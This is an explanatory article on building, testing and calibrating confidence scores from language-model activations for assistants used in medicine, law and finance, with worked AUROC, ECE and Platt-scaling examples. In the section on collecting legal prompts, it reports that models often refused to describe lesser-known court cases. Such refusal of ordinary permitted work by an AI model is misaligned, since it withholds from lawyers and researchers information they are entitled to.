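# Showing Users Confidence Scores Read from an AI Model's Activations in Medicine, Law and Finance

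## What a confidence score read from a model's activations is

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an AI model's answer is to be correct. An AI assistant for doctors, lawyers or bankers can display it beside the answer. Developers can produce the score in several ways, including by using a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the calculations inside the language model.

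Suppose a hospital doctor asks an AI assistant what dose of a blood thinner to give a patient with weak kidneys. The screen shows a dose, two lines of explanation and the words "82% confident". At least four different procedures could have produced that number, and the doctor cannot tell which one did.

The score that takes the least computation is token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every candidate. Suppose the dose took three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.77. Their geometric mean is 0.82, so the software prints 82%. But this measures how likely that exact wording was. If the model could have worded the same dose in five ways, the probability is split among the five.

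The developer can also ask the model how sure it is. The model's reply, such as "82%", is its stated confidence, which it generates the same way it generates any other text.

The software can also ask the model the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this idea by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested their own probe against it in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Ten matching doses give an entropy of 0. Eight answers of 2.5 mg and two of 5 mg give 0.50, and an even split between the two doses gives 0.69. The method needs ten runs of the model where the others need one or two, and the extra computing power matters for an assistant that thousands of people use at once.

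The remaining candidate is the probe.

### Activations, layers and the probe

A language model is a stack of layers, each a block of arithmetic. The two models that Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) studied in *Shared Doubt* have 32 and 36 layers. Every token enters the stack as a list of numbers, typically several thousand. Each layer adds a correction to the list, based on that token and the ones before it, and passes the result to the next layer. These lists are the model's activations, also called hidden states. The model turns the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token, and ordinarily nobody looks at the lists from earlier layers.

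A probe looks at them. In its basic form it is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The offset b is a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z to a number between 0 and 1. Developers set w and b beforehand by fitting them to a large set of answers already marked right or wrong.

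Suppose there are three activations instead of several thousand, with activations h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), weights w = (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) and b = −0.1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 1.6, −0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.6. Adding b gives 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is 0.82, so the screen shows 82%. For a different answer with h = (−1.0, 1.0, 0.5), the same w and b give −0.3 before the sigmoid, and the screen shows 43%.

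The probe responds to a pattern that accompanied correct answers in its training examples, and it does not look up the dose. If the model learned a wrong dose from many web pages, its activations may look much like those behind a well-known fact, and the probe score could be high. Still, the pattern seems related to whether the model can answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) examined models that sometimes reply "I don't know" without being told to, and found that those replies correlated with the probe score.

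What a screen can show depends on which token's activations the probe reads. Moreno Cencerrado et al. read them at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so an assistant could in principle warn a doctor before a dose appears. Kyriakou et al. also read them at the last token of the answer, which yields one score for the whole reply. Obeso et al. scored every token as the model wrote it, so they could flag a suspect name, date or citation inside a long text. Their scale is also reversed, so a high score means that the phrase is probably invented.

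### Ranking answers and stating percentages

A confidence score should give right answers higher scores than wrong ones, and its percentages should match how often the answers are right. A score can do well on one of these and badly on the other. The table gives two sets of scores for ten invented answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 84% | 99% |
| 2 | yes | 82% | 98% |
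| 3 | yes | 80% | 97% |
| 4 | no | 78% | 96% |
| 5 | yes | 76% | 95% |
| 6 | yes | 24% | 94% |
| 7 | no | 22% | 93% |
| 8 | no | 20% | 92% |
| 9 | no | 18% | 91% |
| 10 | no | 16% | 90% |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 23 of them. In the other two, correct answers 5 and 6 score below wrong answer 4. Both scores put the answers in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 23/25, or 0.92.

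A confidence score is calibrated when its percentages match outcomes, so that 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. Score A is well calibrated, since four of the five answers it scores near 80% are correct, as is one of the five it scores near 20%. Score B averages 94.5%, but half of the answers are wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. An evaluator sorts the answers into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its band. With two bands that meet at 50%, Score A has an ECE of 0 and Score B has an ECE of 0.445. The choice of bands can change the result considerably. With ten bands of ten points each, Score A's ECE rises to 0.18, only because each band now holds two or three answers. An ECE from a small test set therefore means little,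 and a hospital that gets one from a vendor should ask how many answers and bands were used.

If a doctor has time to check only five of the ten answers and picks the five with the lowest scores, they catch four of the five errors under either score. But if they check every answer scored below 90%, they check all ten under Score A and none under Score B.

Real measurements have produced something close to Score B. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov put general-knowledge questions in Spanish to Qwen3 8B, a small open model that got only 18% of them right. Token probability ranked the answers about as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.82, but its ECE was 0.61 against the probe's 0.20. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.59. The probe did best on both measures even though it was trained only on French questions. Its score is still not accurate enough to show on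 a ward screen, because an average gap of 20 points between confidence and accuracy is enough to turn an accurate 62% into the doctor's 82%.

A low ECE also proves little by itself. Kyriakou and colleagues included a baseline that labeled answers "correct" at random, about as often as the model had been right in the training data. Averaged over six languages, it had an ECE of 0.04, far better than the probe's, but an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. In the ten-answer table, a label of "50%" on every row would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

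Bad percentages are easier to fix than bad ranking. As Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out, AUROC, which measures ranking, stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the answers in order. Their probe gives a position along a line, not a probability, so a developer who wants percentages has to convert it afterwards.

### The people who read the number

If the conversion works and the 82% is perfectly calibrated, about 82 of every 100 answers with this label are right. The doctor has one answer for one patient, and she cannot tell from the label whether this dose is one of the 18 or so wrong answers.

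Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The doctor fails to do this if she accepts a wrong dose or rejects a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence, as when the patient's chart points to a lower dose and the doctor still uses the one on the screen. Good calibration alone does not show whether displaying a percentage reduces or increases this bias, so that has to be tested in experiments on users.

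The usefulness of a confidence score depends largely on what the reader can do next. A doctor can open a drug reference, a lawyer can read the cited case, and a banker can go back to the client's file. A middling score can prompt them to check the answer if they have time. They are also responsible for the decision, which gives them a reason to check.

Patients, clients and bank customers are usually less able than professionals to check an answer, and many of them came to the assistant because they had no expert to ask. They may also misread the score. A patient who sees "82% confident" beside a dose could easily take it to mean an 82% chance that the drug is safe for them, which is a different claim. Telling a patient to call a pharmacist may help them more than showing a percentage, even if that percentage would help the pharmacist.

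### How often leading models guess

A confidence score would matter much less if models reliably declined the questions they could not answer, but only some models now come close to that. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in domains including health, law and business. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised it in October, dropping questions that had become too easy, so earlier results are not directly comparable with the ones below.

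Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", a misleading name for how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the correct one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, although only a fifth of its responses are wrong.

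The newest figures, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

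Carbon guesses less than Opus 5.5, but it also answers fewer questions correctly. It got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% rate implies about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, with about 37 declined or only partly answered. Opus 5.5 had a net score (right minus wrong) of 48, which together with its 50% rate implies about 65 right and 17 wrong. It is therefore wrong nearly four times as often as Carbon. Its readers see roughly one wrong answer for every four right ones, and a good confidence score would help them tell which are wrong.

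The test measures recall on difficult questions and does not reproduce the conditions of a clinic or law office. An assistant that consults a drug reference before answering may guess much less. The published probe studies above used open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the high guessing rates were found in commercial models whose activations only the companies running them can read. Those companies would have to build the probes themselves or give others access to the activations.

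### What a developer can do with the score

Showing the score would give the doctor who must act on a dose an estimate of whether it is right, which the developer can get with almost no extra computation. Without it, the doctor sees only fluent text. But "82%" looks like a measurement even though it may be 20 points off, and a precise figure encourages more trust than a vaguer one would.

Showing the number is only one of the options, and a developer can combine several of them:

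- Show the score, as a percentage for the whole answer or as shading on single phrases. Obeso and colleagues give an example on legal text, with darker yellow for higher risk and no mark at all on scores below 0.4.
- Show a warning derived from the score. The doctor sees "check this dose" when the score falls below some threshold and never sees a figure. Somebody has to choose the threshold.
- Keep the score out of sight and act on it. The system withholds a low-scoring answer, which researchers call abstention, or passes the question to a pharmacist. Obeso's team built a proof of concept in which the system declines to answer when the probe signals a high risk. The user never has to interpret a probability, but also never learns how close the call was.
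- Do without the probe. In the Spanish test token probability ranked answers almost exactly as well, so a team that only wants to sort answers for human review may not need one.

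## Building the score and checking that it beats simpler ones

To build a probe, a developer needs a large set of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. The developer records the model's activations for those answers, picks a layer and a token position to read, fits the weights on most of the answers and tests the result on the rest. The fitting is quick. It took Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues under three minutes on an ordinary processor, after they had used roughly 160 hours of graphics-card time, mostly to collect activations. Most of the work is in gathering and marking the answers, and mistakes there affect the score users see.

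### Collecting and labeling the answers

Obeso and colleagues wanted a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They took 2,280 existing questions and added about ten times as many, on subjects that included medicine and law. They told the models to give as many specific details as possible, so that the answers would contain plenty of invented ones for the probe to learn from. Their 500 legal prompts cover landmark US cases, because the models often refused to describe lesser-known ones and a refusal contains nothing to label. Lawyers doing research often need the lesser-known cases.

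There were too many details to check by hand, so Obeso's team had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, check them using web search. The model picked out each name, date or citation, looked for evidence, and labeled the detail "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The team counted the last two as fabricated, so a true detail that the search failed to confirm was marked as fabricated in the training data.

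The researchers checked the labels in two ways. First, a person labeled 50 of the same phrases and agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Second, they rewrote Wikipedia passages, planted 904 errors in them and ran the labeling on the result. It caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left alone. Ordinary model output is probably harder to check than Wikipedia.

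These error rates limit what a displayed score can mean. Suppose an assistant writes 100 checkable details and invents 20 of them. At the measured rates, the labeling would flag about 16 of the 20 inventions and about 13 of the 80 true details, so about 13 of its 29 flags would be wrong. A probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would make the same mistakes. The probe's score estimates the chance that an AI model with a search engine would fail to confirm the phrase, but a lawyer who sees "30% risk" beside a citation will take it as the chance that the case does not exist. Testing does not expose these mistakes, because the test labels come from the same source.

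### Choosing a layer and fitting the weights

Obeso and colleagues read the activations at 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues searched for the best layer by trying every second layer in small models and every fourth in large ones. They found that predictions from early layers were poor and that performance leveled off around the middle layers.

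Choosing a probe's layer and other settings requires data separate from the test questions. A developer who tries 40 layers on the test questions and reports the best one is partly reporting luck. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) set aside 20% of the training questions to choose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty on large weights, then ran the chosen probe on the test questions once.

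To score single phrases, Obeso's team applied the sigmoid formula to every token. The result for token i, p_i, is the estimated chance that the token belongs to an invented phrase. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the total penalty, called the loss. For a token in an invented phrase, the penalty is −ln(p_i), which is large when the score is low. For any other token, it is −ln(1 − p_i).

The difficulty is that a label covers a whole phrase while the error may sit in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Suppose an invented phrase has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The separate penalties are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so training would push up the scores of two harmless tokens. The team therefore added a "span-max" term, which penalizes only the highest score in the phrase:

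loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token penalties) + ω × (sum of penalties on each phrase's highest score)

For this phrase the span-max penalty is 0.11, because one token already scores 0.9. If the phrase were genuine, the same score would give a penalty of 2.30, and training would lower it. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each phrase. Tokens inside labeled phrases count ten times as much as the rest, because most of a text falls outside those phrases.

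A more elaborate probe may not help. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the one-line formula with a penalty on large weights matched or beat twelve more complicated designs on three models of about 7 billion parameters. A developer whose probe performs poorly should probably check the labels before trying a more complex design.

Obeso's team did improve results by adding small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the language model itself. These change the text the model writes. An additional penalty during training kept the change small, but a hospital using this version would have to retest the assistant as well as test the probe.

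### What the worked case achieved

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the plain probe had an AUROC of 0.87, the version with adapters 0.90 and semantic entropy 0.71. To apply semantic entropy to long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer just before each name or date, had the model continue it ten times and grouped the continuations by meaning. Low agreement is weaker evidence of error here than on a short question, since a paragraph can continue correctly in many ways. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions that the team kept out of training, the plain probe scored 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.60.

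The case for a probe was weaker on short trivia questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a measure computed from the token probabilities alone scored 0.94, and the plain probe scored 0.92.

An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. With the cutoff set so that 10% of genuine details are wrongly flagged, the version with adapters found 72% of the invented ones. In the example with 20 invented details among 100, it would highlight about 14 of them and miss about 6, and it would also highlight about 8 genuine details. Obeso and colleagues call this insufficient for high-stakes use. They also point out that the method is designed to detect invented items and can miss false statements about real ones. If an assistant cites a real case for something the court never held, there may be no invented name or date to flag.

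### Scoring the question before any answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built their probe more simply. They averaged the activations at the last token of the questions a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new question's score is its position along that direction. As few as 160 labeled questions gave a stable result, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. If medicine requires similar numbers of labeled questions, pharmacists could mark the answers themselves. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses the same token position for medical exam questions.

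But a score computed at this point applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. If the assistant answers 2.5 mg on one run and 5 mg on the next, both doses get the same score, although at most one is right. The score can support a warning that the model tends to fail on questions like this, but it should not appear as a percentage attached to a particular dose.

It also weakens when the model reasons at length before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three reasoning settings, on mathematics problems. They took the most common of five answers and tried to predict from the question whether that answer would be correct.

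| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The model improved while the linear probe got worse. The probe may have got worse because more of the outcome depends on work the model has not yet done when the question ends. The small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum cannot, recovered much of the loss at the high setting but none at the medium one. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe the model during its reasoning, which is an obvious next step. Until someone shows that probing during reasoning works, a developer should test a question-only probe at the reasoning setting that customers will use.

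The probe also does poorly on arithmetic. When Moreno Cencerrado's team trained it on trivia and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. Adjusting a dose for kidney function and working out a loan repayment are both closer to word problems than to trivia.

### Whether the activations add anything

A high AUROC does not prove that the activations were needed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a predictor to learn, from the question's text alone, which questions each model tends to get wrong. On trivia, it beat the probe for five of the six models (0.85 against 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, for example). The probe did better on most new subjects. On naming a city's country, its AUROC was 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.67 for the text predictor. A bank whose assistant answers the same kinds of questions every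 day might do as well with the text predictor until those questions change.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) most strongly challenges the claim that probes beat simpler scores. Small models wrote conclusions from logical premises, and the study compared probes with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With rough labels based on matching keywords, the features had an AUROC of 0.87 and the probe 0.86. When two leading models labeled the answers more accurately, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these better labels, the features had an AUROC of 0.95 and the probe 0.82 for a model of 4 billion parameters.

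This happened because these models failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone could see in the text. A commercial assistant's wrong dose usually looks as tidy as a right one, so ten surface features would probably do worse there, though this is untested. The baselines in Obeso's main comparison used token probabilities or repeated sampling, and none of them learned from labeled text. A classifier trained on labeled text might have found, for instance, that the model invents journal citations more often than countries.

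Villuri and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the wording of the answer could not reveal whether it was correct. A model read premises and a candidate conclusion and had to reply YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, replied YES to all 1,200 items, although half were invalid. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

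Most of this apparent hidden knowledge was available without a probe. Before replying, a model gives every candidate word a raw score, and the margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO. Suppose valid conclusions have margins around 6 and invalid ones around 4. Every margin is above zero, so the model always replies YES, but a cutoff at 5 would separate the two groups. In the experiment, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model, 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion.

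The tasks were artificial and the models small, so these figures may not carry over to a clinic. The gap between the probe and the margin was also wider on short maze problems, which the smallest model could only partly solve. There the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59. Even so, a developer can easily try the margin by asking the model whether its dose is correct and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

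A weak comparison can make a probe look much more useful than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass text through the same layers several times. Adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.15 when the baseline used only token probabilities, and by about 0.05 when it also used features of the question, such as signs of its difficulty. Compared with a simple classifier that read the words the model had written so far, the gain was 0.014, which could be due to chance.

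Test sets can mislead too. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of questions. Four of the six, including a medical one and a legal one, put both a right and a wrong answer into the prompt. Comparing the wording of those answers, without using the model at all, gave an AUROC of 0.71 on the medical collection, 0.89 on the legal one and 0.98 on a popular general one. On one of the two collections where models had written freely, probes trained on labeled answers still reached about 0.91, while methods that needed no labels were close to chance. So probes can work on natural output, but a vendor's AUROC is weak evidence unless the vendor also explains where the wrong answers came from.

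### Stated confidence as a substitute

A probe is needed only if a model's activations are more informative than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the two in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one direction in the activations to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite.

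It also matters whether a developer asks for a confidence rating alone or together with the answer. Miao and Ungar measured how the model's activations differed between questions where it stated high and low confidence, and between questions where its accuracy was high and low. When the model only rated its confidence, the two patterns were weakly similar (up to 0.26). When it had to give a rating and solve the problem in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Many developers would ask for a dose and a confidence figure together, but these results suggest asking for the figure in a separate request.

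The wording of an answer is a poor guide to the model's uncertainty for similar reasons. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how hesitant a model's answers sound with their semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions and 0.05 on another. Combining the two measures usually detected errors better than semantic entropy alone, though the AUROC rose only from 0.792 to 0.797 on the first set, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 on the second. Because hesitant wording is visible in the text, this result also supports trying text-based measures before turning to activations.

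Obeso and colleagues asked their models whether particular sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers and 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones, and training the models to answer this question barely helped. The larger model did better, so current commercial models may do better still. Together these studies are good evidence that a probe beats asking the model, especially on long text. Villuri's objection remains, because a probe can beat the model's stated confidence and still add nothing to token probabilities and a classifier that reads the answer.

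### Who can read the activations

The company that runs a model can record its activations, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, and runs it on their own machines. A hospital with Llama on its own servers could build every probe described above. A law firm that uses a commercial model through an API normally receives only text and, from some providers, token probabilities. The firm would have to ask its provider whether it computes a probe score, whether customers can have the score, and what kinds of questions the provider tested it on.

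A probe can check answers from any model, even one whose activations are unavailable. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate open-weight model, the observer, read the source documents, the question and the finished answer, then trained a probe on the observer's activations. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, and a check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-center graphics card. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer was unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73.

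This probe checks whether the supplied documents support the answer. It would suit a bank's assistant that summarizes a client's file, but it won't catch errors that the summary faithfully repeats from the file. The result also conflicts with that of Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who found all 22 of their methods close to chance on the same benchmark, RAGTruth. They used 500 answers in total, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090, which probably explains much of the difference. A law firm with a few hundred labeled answers should expect a result closer to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's.

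Better models' mistakes may also be harder to detect. Obeso's team found that probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when applied to text written by other models, but did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. A small observer model may lack the knowledge to recognize a large model's mistakes. Rathmayr's team measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of errors caught and is 1.0 at best. Their largest observer scored 0.76 overall, but about 0.40 on the two models that made unsupported statements in only about 10% of their answers.

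### The comparison to run first

Before paying for a probe, a developer should score the same set of answers with every cheaper method available.

| Score | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the question | Text and labeled answers |
| Classifier that reads the answer, including length, hedging and number of citations | Text and labeled answers |
| Stated confidence, requested separately | One more request to the model |
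| Token probability of the answer | Token probabilities |
| Yes/no margin on "Is this answer correct?" | Token probabilities and one more request |
| Semantic entropy | About ten more runs |
| Probe on an observer model | An open-weight model and labeled answers |
| Probe on the assistant itself | The assistant's activations and labeled answers |

The answers should be responses to questions from the assistant's real users, generated at the reasoning setting those users will have. Pharmacists, lawyers or bankers should mark at least the test set. All answers to one question should go in the same set, either training or test, and some topics should appear only in the test set. Otherwise a classifier can score well by memorizing which questions are hard.

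The developer then combines the simpler scores into one prediction, adds the probe score and measures how much the prediction improves. This is a stricter test than comparing the probe with each simpler score separately, because several weak signals together may already contain what the probe detects. Removing the effect of obvious shortcuts, such as prompt length, from the activations also helps. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) subtracted the part of each activation that could be predicted linearly from prompt length. The probe still predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

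The test set has to be large enough to show a difference between two scores. If 50 of 500 answers are wrong and the measured AUROC is 0.80, the true value could be between about 0.72 and 0.88. Comparing both scores on the same answers reduces the uncertainty, but with a test set this small, a gain of 0.02 would still be weak evidence of an improvement.

The number of errors caught is also a more practical basis for a purchase than AUROC. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 1,000 answers a week, 100 of them wrong, and the pharmacists have time to check 200. If they catch 60 of the errors using the simpler scores and 75 when the probe is added, the hospital can weigh 15 more errors caught each week against the cost of running a model whose activations it can read. If they catch only 61 with the probe, the hospital can leave it out and choose its model on other grounds.

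## Turning the score into a percentage and keeping it accurate

A team that keeps the probe after this comparison has a score that ranks answers. Before showing the score as a percentage, the team has to decide what the percentage measures.

Suppose a doctor asks about a patient with a swollen calf. The assistant answers that a blood clot is unlikely, with a chance of about 15%, and that a negative D-dimer (a blood test for clot fragments) would rule one out. Beside the answer the screen shows "90% confident". Readers could take this in at least four ways:

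- The whole answer is correct. Of 100 answers with this label, about 90 contain no error.
- One claim is true, such as the one about the D-dimer test.
- The evidence is strong, perhaps because several large trials support the test.
- The patient has a 90% chance of having a clot.

The last reading contradicts the answer, but a worried patient skimming the text could easily reach it. Treating the score as a measure of how strong the evidence is is a subtler mistake. If the assistant correctly reports that only one small trial exists, its answer deserves a high score even though the evidence is weak.

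A percentage for one claim can also mislead users if they apply it to the whole answer. If an answer makes five claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

A probe estimates whatever its labels recorded. If pharmacists marked whole answers, the percentage applies to the whole answer, and the screen should make that clear. The percentage doesn't measure the chance of disease, which requires a model fitted to patients' diagnoses.

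### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

To convert the score into a percentage, a developer needs answers that have been marked right or wrong and were not used to train the probe. A probe usually separates right from wrong answers better in its training data than in new data, so reusing the training answers would make the percentages too extreme.

Platt scaling takes the probe's raw number z, the one that goes into the sigmoid, and adjusts it with two new numbers:

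p = sigmoid(a·z + c)

The developer finds a and c by minimizing the same kind of penalty as in probe training. Suppose this gives a = 0.5 and c = −0.25. The answer that first showed 82% had z = 1.5, so it now shows sigmoid(0.5 × 1.5 − 0.25) = sigmoid(0.5), or 62%. The answer that showed 43% had z = −0.3 and now shows 40%. The AUROC does not change as long as a is positive.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower percentage. The developer sorts the marked answers by score and gives each right answer 100% and each wrong one 0%. If an answer has a lower percentage than the one scored just below it, the developer merges the two and gives them their average, and keeps merging until the percentages never fall as the score rises.

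In the ten-answer table earlier, Score B gave every answer between 90% and 99%. The four lowest-scoring answers were all wrong, so they get 0%. The next three were right, right and wrong. The last two of these merge at 50%, which is below the 100% of the answer before them, so all three merge at 67%. The top three were right and get 100%. The software would now show "100%" based on three answers.

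This example is extreme, but ties also appear in real data. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the methods on stated confidence in 22 pairings of model and task. Platt scaling kept every distinct confidence level. Isotonic regression cut the average number of levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. A hospital that wants to send the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to a pharmacist cannot pick them out if they are tied with many others.

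*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* also found that Platt scaling did better on medical probes, whose raw scores were badly miscalibrated. On math questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found no consistent winner. Platt scaling is the safer choice with only a few hundred marked answers. Isotonic regression becomes more attractive with thousands, because it can fit curves that Platt scaling, with only two parameters, cannot.

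The developer then measures the ECE on yet more answers. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

N is the number of answers, n_m is the number in band m, acc_m is the share of those that are right, and conf_m is their average score. The sum runs over all bands. Here is an invented test with 100 answers:

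| Band | Answers | Average score | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 50 | 90% | 80% | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| 50–80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 0–50% | 20 | 30% | 50% | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12, and a third of it comes from the lowest band, where answers are correct more often than their scores predict. ECE counts this underconfidence the same as overconfidence, though a doctor is more likely to harm a patient by trusting a wrong dose than by double-checking a correct one. A buyer should therefore ask for the full table of results by band and look at the top band first.

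### What recent methods achieve

About 100 answers marked correct or incorrect may be enough for Platt scaling. *Pinocchio* (2026) scores answers from models whose activations can't be accessed. On subjects missing from its training data, Platt scaling cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.271 to 0.050. The scorer was also worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on those subjects, and Platt scaling did not fix that.

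*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best results among methods that read activations. Its method, CCPS, tests how easily changes to the model's activations could change its answer. For each token of the answer, CCPS takes the last layer's activations and finds the direction that would lower that token's probability fastest. It shifts the activations in that direction in five steps of increasing size and records how the model's next-token probabilities change. A small neural network uses these records to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

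On three sets of exam questions and four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, CCPS had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.09, about 55% lower on average than the best earlier method. On questions that the models answered in free text, which are closest to what a doctor would ask, the reduction averaged only about a third. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE on these questions fell only from 0.088 to 0.080. The AUROC on the free-text questions was 0.66 to 0.71, so many wrong answers still scored higher than right ones.

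Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not list an ordinary probe with Platt scaling among the earlier methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain a developer could get just by fitting Platt scaling's two numbers. CCPS also takes more computation than a plain probe, since it needs a gradient calculation for every token, and its settings may need retuning for each model or task.

Xiao's team had the model rate its own answer from 0 to 9, read the developing rating at several layers and averaged the results. For Llama 3 8B on general exam questions, this gave an ECE of 0.004 but an AUROC of only 0.55, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a low calibration error for a score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

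Developers should convert scores that are easier to obtain, such as a model's stated confidence, in the same way before comparing them with a probe. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how often a model would get a question right over repeated attempts. After isotonic regression, the model's stated confidence had an ECE competitive with that of a linear probe.

### The same band where the assistant is right less often

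Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time on a hospital's general wards, and answers in its 80% band are right about 80% of the time there. The hospital then gives the assistant to a rare-disease clinic, where the questions are harder and it is right only 60% of the time.

The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. On the wards, the odds are 9 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 in the 80% band. Dividing 4 by 9 gives the band's likelihood ratio, 4/9, which means a right answer is 4/9 as likely as a wrong one to land in this band. An "80%" label on the wards should therefore lower the doctor's trust from 90% to 80%.

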